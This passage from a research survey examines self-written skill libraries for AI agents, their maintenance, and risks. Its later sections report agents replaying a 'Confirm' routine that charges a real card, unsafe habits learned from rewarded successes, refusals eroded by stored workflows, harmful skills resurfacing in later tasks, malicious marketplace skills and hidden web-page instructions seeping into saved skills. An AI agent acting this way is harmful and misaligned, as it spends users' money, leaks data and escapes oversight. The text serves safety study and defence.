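Later agents reuse what they store, though unevenly. The plan-caching agent reused plans for nearly half of its financial questions. In most of the audited Codex and Gemini CLI runs on SkillsBench, however, the agents ignored the generated skills. In ContinualSkillBench, GPT-5.3-Codex kept a fairly small library and used it often, while the older GPT-4o wrote more skills and used them less. Guan and colleagues attribute this to narrow skills that GPT-4o saved separately and never merged.

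Frequent reuse can also be a bad sign. In *SkillCraft* (2026), agents save chains of tool calls and can rerun them. Stronger models used a saved chain when it was worthwhile, but weaker ones tended to use chains even when they didn't need them. Some models took more conversation turns on average because they had to select and check saved chains. Evaluations should therefore report reuse counts alongside a measure of success or resource use.

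### Duplicates, over-broad routines and outdated ones

Duplicate routines can keep a needed routine out of the search results. Suppose the shopping agent has saved add_product, buy_item and put_in_cart after three different runs, and all three do the same thing. When a user needs batteries by Friday, the search returns only these three and leaves out the routine for choosing a delivery date, so the agent orders the right batteries but they arrive on Monday. Duplicates also make repairs unreliable, because correcting one copy leaves the others wrong.

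An over-broad routine causes a different error, in which the agent does more than the user asked. A routine called "shop" might cover searching, comparing prices and buying. When a user asks which of two chargers is cheaper, the agent follows the routine to the end and puts a charger in the cart. The routine works for most requests, so its average success rate may look acceptable despite this error.

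Outdated routines can fail without a visible error. Suppose the shop introduces monthly deliveries and selects them by default. The add_product routine still taps the same buttons and the cart still shows the charger, so the stop condition holds, but the user now gets a charger every month. A redesign that removes a button would be easier to notice. The ready-made shortcuts in MAS-Bench kept working through several app updates, but most don't depend on the layout of the screen.

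*FinEvolveBench* (2026) tests stored experience in finance, where conditions change, tasks rarely repeat and it is hard to tell which decision led to a result. Adding a method for storing experience didn't consistently improve the system, and some methods made it worse. Results varied with the method, the model and how far ahead the agent had to predict.

### Maintaining a library with scores

SELM treats maintenance as a repeated cycle.

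1. The agent attempts a batch of training tasks with three retrieved skills for each.
2. The system selects the runs whose results differed most from the average utility of their skills. A failure with highly rated skills, for example, is more informative than a failure with poor ones.
3. A model analyses these runs separately for each category of task, so that lessons about finance don't overwrite lessons about cybersecurity. It then proposes to add, edit, upvote, downvote or delete skills.
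4. The system tries the changed library on a separate set of selection tasks and keeps the changes only if the score improves.
5. Skills that have done badly go to a "graveyard", and no new skill may take their names.

The system keeps a confidence score and a utility score for each skill. An upvote raises confidence by 1, and a downvote lowers it by 1. After each round, the new utility is 60% of the old utility plus 40% of the average result on the latest tasks that used the skill. The system retires a skill if its utility drops below a threshold or its confidence drops below zero.

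Hu and colleagues tested the parts by removing them and running Claude Opus 4.6 on spreadsheet tasks. In the table, "slow updates" are less frequent revisions based on a full pass through the training tasks, and "summary skills" record patterns that persisted over such a pass.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 56.5% |
| Without summary skills | 53.1% |
| Without the graveyard | 50.4% |
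| Without utility in the ranking | 49.2% |
| Without any utility score | 46.3% |
| No skills at all | 44.3% |
| Without summary skills and slow updates | 42.7% |
| Without the test on selection tasks | 42.5% |

Without the test on selection tasks, the agent scored 1.8 points lower than with no library. That gap is too small to establish harm, but the library's benefit disappeared entirely, so the model's proposed changes were evidently often bad.

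A larger library didn't help by itself. When the small model Qwen3-30B-A3B used SELM, the library grew from five skills to ten in the first pass, but success on the selection tasks stayed at 17.5%. In the next pass, the system added two skills and downvoted four, and success rose to 30.0%. With the final library of 11 skills, the model succeeded on 36.43% of held-out tasks, compared with 30.0% without skills. The lack of improvement in the first pass suggests that changes can pass the system's test without raising the score, although the system is described as requiring an improvement.

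SELM would respond quickly to a skill that stopped working, lowering a utility of 0.9 to 0.54, 0.32 and then 0.19 over three rounds of failures. But if the selection tasks date from before a shop's redesign, the system would reject a correct new version of add_product because it fails on the old screens. The graveyard blocks skills by name, so the same bad advice could also return under a different name.

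A low score doesn't show whether the skill was wrong or the agent ignored it. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolve Where It Matters*, have a model mark each instruction in a skill as followed, not followed or not relevant to the run. In one example, a skill included an instruction to settle a total in US dollars, but the agent skipped it because all the orders were in euros and it saw nothing to convert. The instruction was right, so the revision only adds that the agent must convert even when all orders share a currency. With GPT-5.5 on SkillsBench, removing these marks reduced the number of repaired failures by 20.8%, or five tasks out of 24.

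### Links between routines

Many tasks need several routines in a particular order. To heat an egg and put it on a table, a household agent has to find the egg, pick it up, heat it and then place it. A search by similarity may return all four routines without showing their order. *SKILLGRAPH* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores three kinds of link between routines: one must come before another, one improves another, or two often appear together in successful runs. The system starts with general routines and those for the type of task, follows the links to related routines, and sorts up to eight of them so that prerequisites come first.

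The links and usage records also drive maintenance.

| Action | When it happens |
|---|---|
| Merge two skills | Their sets of linked skills overlap by at least 85% |
| Split a skill | At least 10 uses, with 15–40% success |
| Retire a skill | At least 20 uses, with less than 15% success |
| Remove a link | Its weight falls below 0.05 |

A successful run adds 0.05 to the weight of each link it used, and at every checkpoint the system multiplies all weights by 0.99.

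These rules are better suited to skills that never worked than to skills that have gone out of date. Suppose a skill has succeeded in 80 of 100 uses and then fails every time because an app has changed. If the system counts every use from the beginning, the skill must fail 100 times before its success rate drops to 40% and the system splits it. The rate would fall below 15% only after 434 failures. Similarly, a link that starts at 0.3 and plays no part in any successful run would survive 178 checkpoints.

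SkillGraph trains the agent's model at the same time, using the reinforcement-learning method GRPO. Li and colleagues report these success rates for ALFWorld (the household game) and WebShop (a simulated shop).

| Version | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 93.1% | 84.4% |
| Without the graph | 89.9% | 72.7% |
| With the graph, but not used for retrieval | 59.4% | 79.7% |
| With a graph that never changes | 78.2% | 70.3% |
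| Without initial training on examples | 73.4% | 67.2% |
| Ordinary GRPO, no skills | 77.6% | 66.1% |

Maintenance made a large difference on both ALFWorld and WebShop. The value of the links is harder to judge. On ALFWorld, ignoring the graph during retrieval lowered the score by 33.7 points, but the version without a graph scored only 3.2 points lower. That version's scores are identical to those of SkillRL, an earlier system with a flat library, so they are probably SkillRL's results and not a test of SkillGraph with one part removed. The complete SkillGraph system scored 3.2 points higher than SkillRL on ALFWorld and 11.7 higher on WebShop, but these gains reflect every difference between the two systems.

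The library grew from about 20 skills to about 140 during training, but the number in use levelled off earlier as the system retired failing ones. Prompts stayed shorter than with a flat library.

### Using part of a routine

A stored routine may fit a new task only partly. If a user wants to repeat last week's shopping order but collect it in person, the routine's purchase steps still apply but its delivery step doesn't. The *SkillLens* system stores skills as trees that run from general policies through strategies and procedures down to single actions. When a tree is retrieved, a model called the verifier accepts each part, breaks it down further, rewrites it or skips it. For the shopping order, it would accept the purchase steps and rewrite the delivery step.

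The main test was finding the code responsible for a bug. The table shows how often the agent's top answer was right and how many tokens each rewriting method used.

| Version | File | Module | Function | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 58.87% | 55.56% | 37.37% | – |
| Complete SkillLens | 61.13% | 59.26% | 43.68% | 16.4 |
| Without following links between skills | 60.00% | 54.07% | 36.31% | – |
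| Rewriting only the top skill | 61.51% | 57.78% | 45.79% | 78.4 |
| Rewriting every part | 60.37% | 55.56% | 45.26% | 115.5 |

Without the links, the system did no better than the plain agent at finding the right module or function, so most of the benefit came from finding related skills. Selective rewriting mainly saved tokens. It used 79% fewer tokens than rewriting the whole top skill, but took only about 10% less time and was less accurate on two of the three measures.

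SkillLens also reports 51.31% success on ALFWorld, against 45.00% for the plain agent, but the 51.31% is the average of the success rates for six types of task, while the 45.00% counts every task equally. The results for the six types fit a test of 140 tasks. On that count, SkillLens completed 70 tasks (50.0%), seven more than the plain agent and four more than each of the two other skill systems tested.

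Quadrupling the starting library raised total retrieval time from 18.3 to 58.7 minutes and the main agent's token use by 23%. A bigger collection is therefore worthwhile only if it adds enough successes or savings to make up for slower searches.

### Do the gains build up over many tasks?

ContinualSkillBench gives an agent 100 tasks in a row in each of five fields: law, finance, healthcare, mathematics and office work. The tasks run from easy to hard, with related ones close together. After each task, the agent gets feedback and may write or revise skills. Later tasks are new but overlap with earlier ones. By one automatic measure, 69.5% of tasks need at least one core skill that an earlier task also needed.

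Guan and colleagues compared an agent that works through tasks in sequence with one that starts each task with no history and no skills. Working in sequence raised the average score in 13 of 15 combinations of model and field, by 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the tasks where both versions produced a valid answer, GPT-5.3-Codex gained 0.098, GPT-4o 0.077 and Claude Opus 4.7 0.058.

Averages over a whole sequence don't show whether the benefit grows. The agent might improve steadily, or it might learn the expected answer format in the first few tasks and nothing afterwards. In healthcare, GPT-5.3-Codex got 32.1% of the exact-answer questions right without history and 85.7% in sequence. Opus 4.7 got 75.0% right without history, so GPT-5.3-Codex's lower starting score may reflect how it wrote its answers more than gaps in its medical knowledge. Comparing the two conditions separately for tasks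 1–20, 21–40 and so on would show when the gain appears.

Other tests let agents practice before giving them new tasks. In *EvoAgentBench* (2026), agents learn from training tasks in four domains and then attempt different tasks that need the same abilities. The methods all get the same experience and differ only in how they store and reuse it. Agents using the automatic methods did much worse than agents given the benchmark's own reference skills. Part of that gap may come from retrieval, because the curators also chose which reference skill to use for each task.

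*SkillLearnBench* (2026) has 20 tasks with 100 instances between them. A method writes one skill per task, and the agent then uses it on all of that task's instances, so the benchmark tests new cases of a familiar task but not new kinds of task. The designers chose tasks that are hard without a skill and solvable with one written by a person, which favours skills. Tan and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on 50 problems from this benchmark. It solved 19 without a skill, 21 with a skill it had written beforehand and 39 after up to five revisions of the skill. They revised each skill on the same problem they scored and stopped at the first success, so the 39 include some lucky retries and don't measure transfer to other problems.

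SkillCraft gives agents the same prompts and tools whether or not they may save chains of tool calls. It reports that repeated reuse made long chains more successful and more efficient, even though some models took extra turns. In *EvoLink-Bench* (2026), however, which uses long streams of tasks that depend on one another, updates to what the agent stored didn't necessarily improve its later work, and the benefit differed between domains and even between streams.

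The clearest sign so far that a growing library helps is a drop in cost. The plan-caching agent spent far less on the last fifth of the financial questions than on the first. The evidence on success rates is consistent with an early gain that depends on how similar the tasks are, but it doesn't establish that an agent keeps improving as its library grows.

### Keeping earlier runs instead of writing skills

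An agent that works through tasks in sequence can also learn by rereading its earlier runs. Guan and colleagues tested this with two models in three fields. One version of the agent kept its earlier work and feedback in the model's input, while another kept the same material and could also write skills.

| Model and field | No history | Earlier runs in context | Earlier runs and skills |
|---|---|---|---|
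| GPT-5.3-Codex, law | 0.585 | 0.615 | 0.629 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, finance | 0.435 | 0.482 | 0.495 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, healthcare | 0.379 | 0.655 | 0.614 |
| Opus 4.7, law | 0.556 | 0.608 | 0.595 |
| Opus 4.7, finance | 0.414 | 0.398 | 0.442 |
| Opus 4.7, healthcare | 0.422 | 0.658 | 0.631 |
| Average | 0.465 | 0.569 | 0.568 |

Agents that kept earlier runs and also wrote skills scored no higher on average than agents that only kept the runs. On tasks with valid answers in all three conditions, agents averaged 0.469 with neither, 0.585 with earlier runs, and 0.582 with both. Most of the gain from earlier runs came from healthcare tasks. In law and finance, keeping earlier runs raised the average by about 0.03, and doing both raised it by about 0.04.

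With skills, the agent scored higher on exact-answer questions in five of six comparisons and tied in the other, but on open-ended questions it did better without them in five of six. Guan and colleagues suggest that a skill helps with fixed procedures and strict formats but can lead the agent to follow an old pattern when the task needs something different.

Both versions kept their earlier runs, so the experiment doesn't test whether skills can replace those runs. If each task adds 5,000 tokens, the hundredth task starts with 495,000 tokens of history, which the model has to process at every step unless the harness shortens it. A few short skills that preserved most of the history's benefit would require much less processing, even if using them alongside the full history didn't improve results.

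Retrieving only the relevant runs could also save tokens. In a comment on the *ContinualSkillBench* page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and papers, the researchers report that retrieval did worse than keeping everything in context, though they call the results preliminary. In SkillEvolBench, by contrast, summaries of runs from the right family of tasks helped more than skills did. The model probably also matters. In the plan-caching study, a small model did better with short templates than with complete logs of earlier runs. Large models that accept long inputs may lose little by keeping whole runs, while a small model may need a stored routine to get any use from the same experience.

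## Risks of routines that nobody has reviewed

Replacing a long history with a few short routines saves tokens, but the agent then acts on instructions that perhaps no person has ever read. A routine can raise the success rate and still do harm that the success rate doesn't count, such as spending a user's money or sending out private files. The argument for worrying about this has four premises:

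1. A routine runs without the reasoning that produced it. The agent saves "tap Confirm" but not the reason why tapping it was safe.
2. The conditions that made the routine safe can change.
3. A routine outlasts the run it came from, and other agents may start using it.
4. A library can grow faster than people can read it.

If all four are true, an agent can keep repeating a harmful action that it would have avoided by thinking the task through again, and people may not notice for a long time.

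### Objections to the premises

A fixed script is easier to inspect and test than an agent that reasons through the task anew each time. The script always takes the same steps, so people can read it once and test it automatically on many cases before relying on it. The agent may press the wrong button on its hundredth run for a reason nobody could have found beforehand. Written skills have less of this advantage than scripts, because the model still chooses each action when it follows them.

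Being able to inspect a routine also helps only if someone does so. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) describes an automated audit of 31,132 public skills. According to *SkillProbe* (2026), the audit found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them, and skills with scripts were 2.12 times as likely to have one. This shows that many people publish scripts with flaws that an inspection could have caught. It doesn't show that scripts are harder to inspect, since they may do riskier jobs or give a detector more to find.

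Changing conditions affect all software, and many changes break a routine before it can do any harm. The dangerous changes are those that cause no visible failure, as when the shop made monthly deliveries the default and add_product kept running.

Persistence can also be an advantage, because one edit to a shared routine corrects it for every agent that uses it. A mistake that a model repeats when it reasons from scratch can't be fixed this way. But an edit that introduces an error also reaches every agent that uses the routine. Nous Research, which makes an agent called Hermes, warns users that Hermes can modify skills in a shared team folder unless file permissions prevent it. Other agents could then follow a mistaken edit before anyone has read it.

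The skill libraries in experiments are often small. If each skill is about 1,500 words long, a person could read SELM's final 11 in roughly an hour and SkillGraph's 140 in about 14 hours. *Technical Report* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), an audit by the security company Snyk, describes manual review of public marketplaces as infeasible. People could read only the routines that spend money, delete files or send data, but they would need a reliable way to identify them. Earlier reviews also go out of date if an agent revises its skills after every task.

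The argument is therefore most convincing for routines whose effects are hard to undo and for those that agents share or often rewrite. It also depends on how much harm the library adds, since agents without routines make harmful mistakes too.

### A "Confirm" button learned in a test account

Suppose an agent practises ordering in a shop's test account, where orders cost nothing. Every successful run ends with a tap on "Confirm", and the agent saves this routine:

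```
place_order(product) -> ordered / failed

Use when:   the shopping app is open and the user wants
            to buy a named product
Steps:      1. Put {product} in the cart.
            2. Open the checkout.
            3. Tap "Confirm".
Stop when:  an order number appears   -> ordered
```

A week later, a user signed in to a real account asks the agent to get a charger ready to order. The request matches the routine's "use when" line, so the agent runs the routine, and the shop charges the user's card.

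The agent may originally have reasoned that confirming was harmless because the account was a test account, but the routine doesn't include that reasoning. Because the practice runs all used the same account, comparing them wouldn't show that the account matters.

The objection about scripts is partly right here. Anyone who read the routine would see "Tap Confirm" and could ask whether the agent should check with the user first. Running it in the test account would not reveal this problem, because the order would go through every time. A useful test would have to treat confirming the order as an action that needs permission.

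The same tap has a different effect in the place where the routine now runs. A one-month expiry date wouldn't have helped, because nothing in the shop has changed since the practice runs. Even if the user cancels the order, the agent can do the same thing next week unless someone edits the routine. The size of the library only affects how likely someone is to read the routine before it runs.

An agent without the routine might also have misread the request and pressed the button, but it would at least have looked at the payment page first. A shortcut that runs all three steps as a single action can pass that page without calling the model, so shortcuts probably add more risk than written skills. With either kind of routine, a harness that asks the user before every payment would prevent the harm. This case is therefore at least as good a reason to limit what routines can do as it is to review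 them.

### Honest errors made permanent

An agent can save a mistake without harmful outside influence. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. In one pair, the agent first unpacks an ordinary archive and may save a tool for this. It must then unpack another archive, which may contain a file meant to overwrite something elsewhere on the computer.

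A model judge found unsafe behaviour on the second task in an average of 65.5% of cases across eight models, ranging from 56% for Gemini-2.5-Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. The saved tool had a flaw in 34.5% of all cases. In another 31%, the tool was sound but the agent left out a necessary check when using it, which a review of the tool alone wouldn't have revealed.

These results don't show how much harm came from saving the tool, because the reported rates include no comparison with agents that wrote a new tool for the second archive. Those agents might make the same mistake.

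One of Shao and colleagues' hand-made cases is closer to the "Confirm" button example. An agent wrote a tool that removed personal details, such as names and phone numbers, from customer records. The tool suited those records, but the agent later used it on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients.

To prevent such errors, Shao and colleagues propose scanning each new tool before the agent stores it, then having a model check it again whenever the agent uses it in a new setting. They didn't test either step. If each routine also had a record of the runs it came from, people who discovered a mistaken run could find and repair every routine based on it. These records matter more when agents build new routines from old ones because, as Jiang and colleagues point out, early errors can carry over into later routines.

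### Routines that outlive their conditions

A skill may depend on a particular version of a program, a web address or a login method. An ordinary monitor can report that one of these has changed, but it can't tell whether the skill depends on it. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, built a system called SkillGuard to make this distinction. It turns each assumption in a skill into a record with four parts:

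c = (type, role, value, evidence)

Each detail in a skill has either an operational or an incidental role. Version 2.3 of a program is operational if the skill tells the agent to install it, and incidental if a comment only mentions that someone once used it. SkillGuard raises an alarm only when a change affects an operational assumption.

Fan and colleagues tested ways to detect outdated skills on 281 changes that made a skill outdated, 107 of them from real software registries and changelogs, and on 599 cases in which the skill remained valid. Checks that ignored the role of each value had a false-positive rate of 40%, while SkillGuard raised no false alarms on the 599 valid cases. With the best of the models tested, SkillGuard detected 76% of known changes. In a separate test on 49 real skills, without being given the changes, at least 86% of its alarms were correct, but this test didn't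 measure how many changes it missed.

A model also repaired 78% of outdated skills in one round when it was told which assumption had failed, compared with 10% when told only that the skill was out of date. For simple value changes, however, a repair counted as successful if the new value appeared in the skill and the old one was gone, which doesn't prove that the skill worked.

Fan and colleagues measured whether skills were outdated, not whether they did harm. SkillGuard can infer some unstated assumptions from a skill's text, such as the format of a reply, but nothing in the text of the place_order routine indicates that it came from a test account.

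Some products automatically remove unused skills. According to Nous Research, Hermes marks a skill as stale after 30 days without use and archives it after 90. But a routine that the agent uses every day never reaches either limit, even if the conditions it was written for changed months ago. Hermes can also use a model to review its skills and repair or merge them, but this step is off by default.

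### Unsafe habits that scored well

An agent that keeps whatever earned a good score can learn something its users never wanted. Shao and colleagues call this kind of unintended change "misevolution" and tested several forms of it.

In one experiment, a coding agent called SE-Agent spent three rounds on ordinary software repairs and drew general strategies from its runs. When it was then asked to write harmful code, it refused 99.4% of requests without the strategies in its prompt and 54.4% with them. The share of requests that achieved their harmful purpose rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. More than half of the requests it no longer refused still failed to achieve that purpose, so the fall in refusals overstates the rise in harm.

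Another experiment gave agents 40 invented work histories from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In a customer-service history, for example, refunds might have earned high ratings. The agent then received a new request for which the previously successful action was wrong. Seven models acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without the history. Because the researchers wrote the histories, the experiment shows that models can learn a bad lesson from past successes, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in real work.

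The researchers also simulated 100 rounds of customer service. The agent behaved safely on the test requests until round 60, when its safety collapsed. According to its logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Each check used only ten test requests, but the case shows how a single reward might start a habit.

Shao and colleagues' experiment with AFlow, which automatically rewrites an agent's workflow to raise its score, is their most troubling for human review. A person who read the resulting workflow would probably see nothing wrong with it. After 20 rounds of optimisation on harmless coding tasks, the workflow made three independent attempts at each task and combined them into one answer. On harmful requests, refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the rate of harmful success rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The researchers found that the final step tended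 to select the most detailed answer, which could also be the most harmful.

#### Stored workflows from harmless tasks

Some of these experiments tested stored memories more than routines. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested routines more directly in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They used Agent Workflow Memory to store workflows from harmless tasks only, then compared how often seven models carried out harmful requests before and after they had these workflows.

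| Model | BrowserART (web) | Agent-SafetyBench (web) | SafeAgentBench (household) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% → 50.0% | 56.9% → 63.6% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% → 23.0% | 34.6% → 37.7% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% → 61.0% | 39.7% → 42.5% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0% → 53.0% | 45.9% → 51.1% | 25.3% → 28.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0% → 76.0% | 51.8% → 54.2% | 20.1% → 27.9% |
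| Qwen3-14B | 62.0% → 73.0% | 56.2% → 58.1% | 20.4% → 29.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% → 77.0% | 56.6% → 58.4% | 15.6% → 21.2% |

All 21 rates rose, by an average of 11.9, 3.4 and 7.7 percentage points on the three benchmarks. Some of the individual changes are small, but it is unlikely that all 21 rates would rise by chance.

The longer prompt wasn't the main cause. In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues used ReasoningBank, which keeps adding experience as the agent works. This experience raised GPT-4o's rate on BrowserART from 37% to 51%, while extra instructions of the same length raised it only to 38%. Retrieving more items of experience at once also made the agent less safe.

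Zhao and colleagues explain this as a bias towards acting, because workflows from harmless tasks describe how to complete a task but not when to refuse. They also read the cases in which an agent had switched from safe to unsafe behaviour. In the household tests, between 18% and 39% of these switches, depending on the model, happened mainly because the experience helped the agent format its answer correctly. Those agents had previously failed to carry out the request, but they may have been no more careful. So part of the decline in safety comes from a gain in ability, which still leads to more harm if nothing else stops the agent.

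When the agent's stored experience also included refusals of harmful requests, it carried out fewer such requests but also completed fewer ordinary tasks. In Shao and colleagues' tests, a prompt warning the agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself had a moderate effect. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%, and the average rate of bad decisions in the invented histories fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

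#### Saving a harmful success

A more direct danger is that an agent completes a harmful task, saves the method and repeats it when nobody has asked for anything harmful. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to set up a project so that it sends private settings files to an outside address, and to save this as the standard setup. Much later, someone asks only for the standard setup, and the agent sends out the files again.

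Mao and colleagues built 25 sequences of 21 tasks to test this. Each sequence alternates blocks of three harmful and three harmless tasks until the agent has done nine of each. The harness then clears everything except the skill library, and the agent attempts three new, harmless tasks. This design separates the three steps needed for a skill to do harm: the agent writes an unsafe skill, retrieves it later and follows it.

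Researchers tested 21 combinations of four agents and six methods for creating skills. All 21 created unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the final session, and 15 caused harm in that session. On average, 13.1% of the final tasks led to harm. When the researchers replaced the harmful practice tasks with harmless ones, the figure was 1.5%, so most of the harm came from the harmful practice tasks.

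The count of 15 makes the problem look more uniform than it was. Each combination had 75 final tasks, so one harmful run gives a rate of 1.3%. OpenClaw had that rate both with a method called SkillClaw and with no library. At the other extreme, a method called EvoSkill led to harm in 25–31% of final tasks with every agent.

In two combinations that Mao and colleagues studied more closely, the average rate rose from 16.0% without harmful practice to 35.3% after three harmful tasks and 41.3% after nine. Most of the increase came from the first three tasks. After those three tasks, success on the harmless final tasks also rose from 30.0% to 55.3%, so a developer who looked only at success would have seen an improvement.

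The researchers chose types of task in which a harmful success had already produced an unsafe skill or later harm, so these rates don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. All four agents used the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, which completed 44–65% of the harmful tasks even without a library. A model that refused more of them would have fewer harmful successes to save.

### Content planted by outsiders

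The best-documented real cases involve skills that people published to cause harm. In the ClawHavoc campaign, described by Jiang and colleagues, attackers placed 1,184 malicious skills in ClawHub, a public marketplace for users of the agent OpenClaw. One account published 677 of them. The skills stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency, and many imitated popular skills under similar names. A skill's popularity did not show that it was safe, since someone had used 4,000 fake downloads to push a skill with critical flaws to the top of the ranking.

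ClawHavoc shows what can happen when agents run instructions that nobody has checked. The skills involved came from third parties, so it isn't evidence that agents write malicious routines themselves.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examined 3,984 public skills in February 2026 and confirmed by hand that 76, or 1.9%, were malicious. Eight of these were still available when the team published its results. Their scanner found at least one critical problem in 534 skills, or 13.4%. They didn't have time to check every flagged skill, so the 76 are a minimum, and some of the 534 may be harmless. Snyk develops the scanner, so it has an interest in the problem, although it has released the scanner publicly.

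Other counts vary widely. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a collection of 98,380 public skills in which researchers confirmed malicious behaviour in 157, or 0.16%. It also cites a Cisco report of more than 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, about 20% of the marketplace. The share evidently depends on the marketplace, the date and how much proof the researchers required.

Automated scanners disagree too. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compared three of them on 67,453 skills and found that 81.9% of flags came from a single scanner, while agreement among all three was 0.69%. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that at least one of five scanners flagged 122 of 755 skills with more than 1,000 installations. By contrast, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no critical problems in the 100 most popular skills on the same site.

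False alarms make it hard to replace human reviewers with scanners. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), a scanner from Cisco caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. If 20 of 1,000 skills were malicious, close to the share that Snyk confirmed, the scanner would catch about 18 of them at those rates and flag about 540 harmless skills, so only about one flag in 31 would be correct.

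Outsiders can also influence routines that an agent writes itself. If a web page contains hidden instructions and the agent follows them during a run, the resulting steps may end up in a saved skill, which a marketplace scanner would never check.

### Whether safeguards reduce harm

Six safeguards come up repeatedly. The table applies each to the "Confirm" case and gives the measured effect on harm, if there is one.

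| Safeguard | In the "Confirm" case | Measured effect on harm |
|---|---|---|
| Records of origin | Show that the routine came from a test account | None measured separately |
| Tests in isolation | Miss the problem if they check only that the order succeeds | None measured |
| Limited permissions | Block the payment or ask the user first | Some indirect evidence |
| Trust levels | Require approval until the routine has a good record | None measured |
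| Expiry dates | Do nothing about a recent routine | None for dates; slight for removal after harm |
| Human approval | A reader would probably notice the button | None measured |

Mao and colleagues ran the main experiment on safeguards, using a system called SafeEvolve. When the agent writes a skill, one model looks for unsafe passages and another may delete or narrow them but can't add text. When the agent later searches the library, the system ranks skills by their usefulness minus their risk. It also removes a skill after enough evidence of harm. A variant called SafeEvolve-UP accepts a repair only if the skill still works on a small set of harmless tasks.

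The tests of these and other protections used OpenClaw and two ways of writing skills, so each row covers 150 harmless final tasks. The numbers of harmful runs are calculated from the published percentages.

| Protection | Harmful runs, of 150 | Retrieved an unsafe skill | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 35.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve's controls, judging only usefulness | 12 | 30.7% | 72.0% |
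| SecureClaw | 7 | 24.7% | 60.0% |
| ClawKeeper | 11 | 25.3% | 59.3% |
| SafeEvolve | 6 | 8.7% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 8 | 11.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve had the fewest harmful runs but completed the fewest tasks. SecureClaw, an existing tool that applies fixed security rules to an OpenClaw installation, had only one more harmful run and completed 29 more tasks. SecureClaw also had one fewer harmful run than SafeEvolve-UP and completed more tasks. Agents protected by SecureClaw still retrieved unsafe skills nearly a quarter of the time, so much of the benefit seems to come from stopping harmful actions, not from removing unsafe skills from the library. This supports limiting what an agent can do, though Mao and colleagues didn't test permissions separately.

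Even the version based only on usefulness cut harmful runs from 32 to 12 and raised task completion. Some unsafe skills were evidently also poor skills, and ordinary maintenance removed them or ranked them lower.

Removing skills after harm occurred reduced SafeEvolve's harmful runs only from eight to six, and it lowered task completion from 60.7% to 40.7%. This step also depends on the system noticing the harm, which is much easier in a test environment than in a real account.

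Jiang and colleagues propose four trust levels. At the lowest, the agent sees only a skill's name and description. At the second, it can also read the instructions. At the third, it can act on them with the user's approval or inside an isolated environment. At the highest, it can act within set limits without asking each time. A skill moves up after a good record and down after one violation. They report no test of the scheme, and the "Confirm" case shows a possible gap, because place_order could earn its good record in the test account. To close that gap, the harness would need to keep a separate record for each setting where a routine runs.

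They also recommend that authors sign their skills and that users stay on a fixed version until they choose to update. A signature shows who wrote a skill and that nobody has altered it since, but an honest author can sign a skill that contains a mistake. Fixed versions don't help if a skill downloads new instructions each time it runs, as some skills in the Snyk audit do.

The experiments don't measure how often people would reject an unsafe skill, although human approval is the most obvious safeguard. Mao and colleagues had a model rate, from 1 to 5, how legitimate the unsafe steps would look to a reviewer. For skills written with a method called AutoSkill, the average was about 4 for each of the four agents. If human reviewers see the steps the same way, many unsafe skills would pass a quick reading. Approval is easier to get right when an agent asks for it just before paying, deleting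 or sending something, because the person can judge the specific action.

### What benchmarks score and what products allow

SkillsBench, SkillEvolBench, EvoClawBench, ContinualSkillBench and MAS-Bench score task success, and some also measure cost. None of them has a separate score for harm. An agent could order the charger a user asked for, send the user's address to a stranger and still pass. Skill-Use's score includes whether the agent avoids forbidden operations, but it tests existing skills, not ones the agent has learned.

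Safety benchmarks often give an agent a harmful prompt or file and test whether it obeys. According to Mao and colleagues, no earlier benchmark tracked a skill from the task where an agent wrote it to a later task where it caused harm. Systems for improving skills can also miss such harm. For example, the tree-search method of Huang and colleagues looks for the skill with the highest performance score, within limits on structure and length. If harm doesn't lower the score, the search may select a harmful skill.

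Some current products let agents save skills without approval. Hermes can write skills from its own work and, according to Nous Research's *Skills System*, saves them without approval unless the user has turned on an approval step. Jiang and colleagues report that OpenClaw combines skills generated by the agent with skills from other people, and they list marketplace scanning among its controls.

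A product's built-in scanner may not cover skills that the agent writes itself. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that the scanner in Hermes blocked only one of 40 harmful test cases when the agent was writing its own skills.
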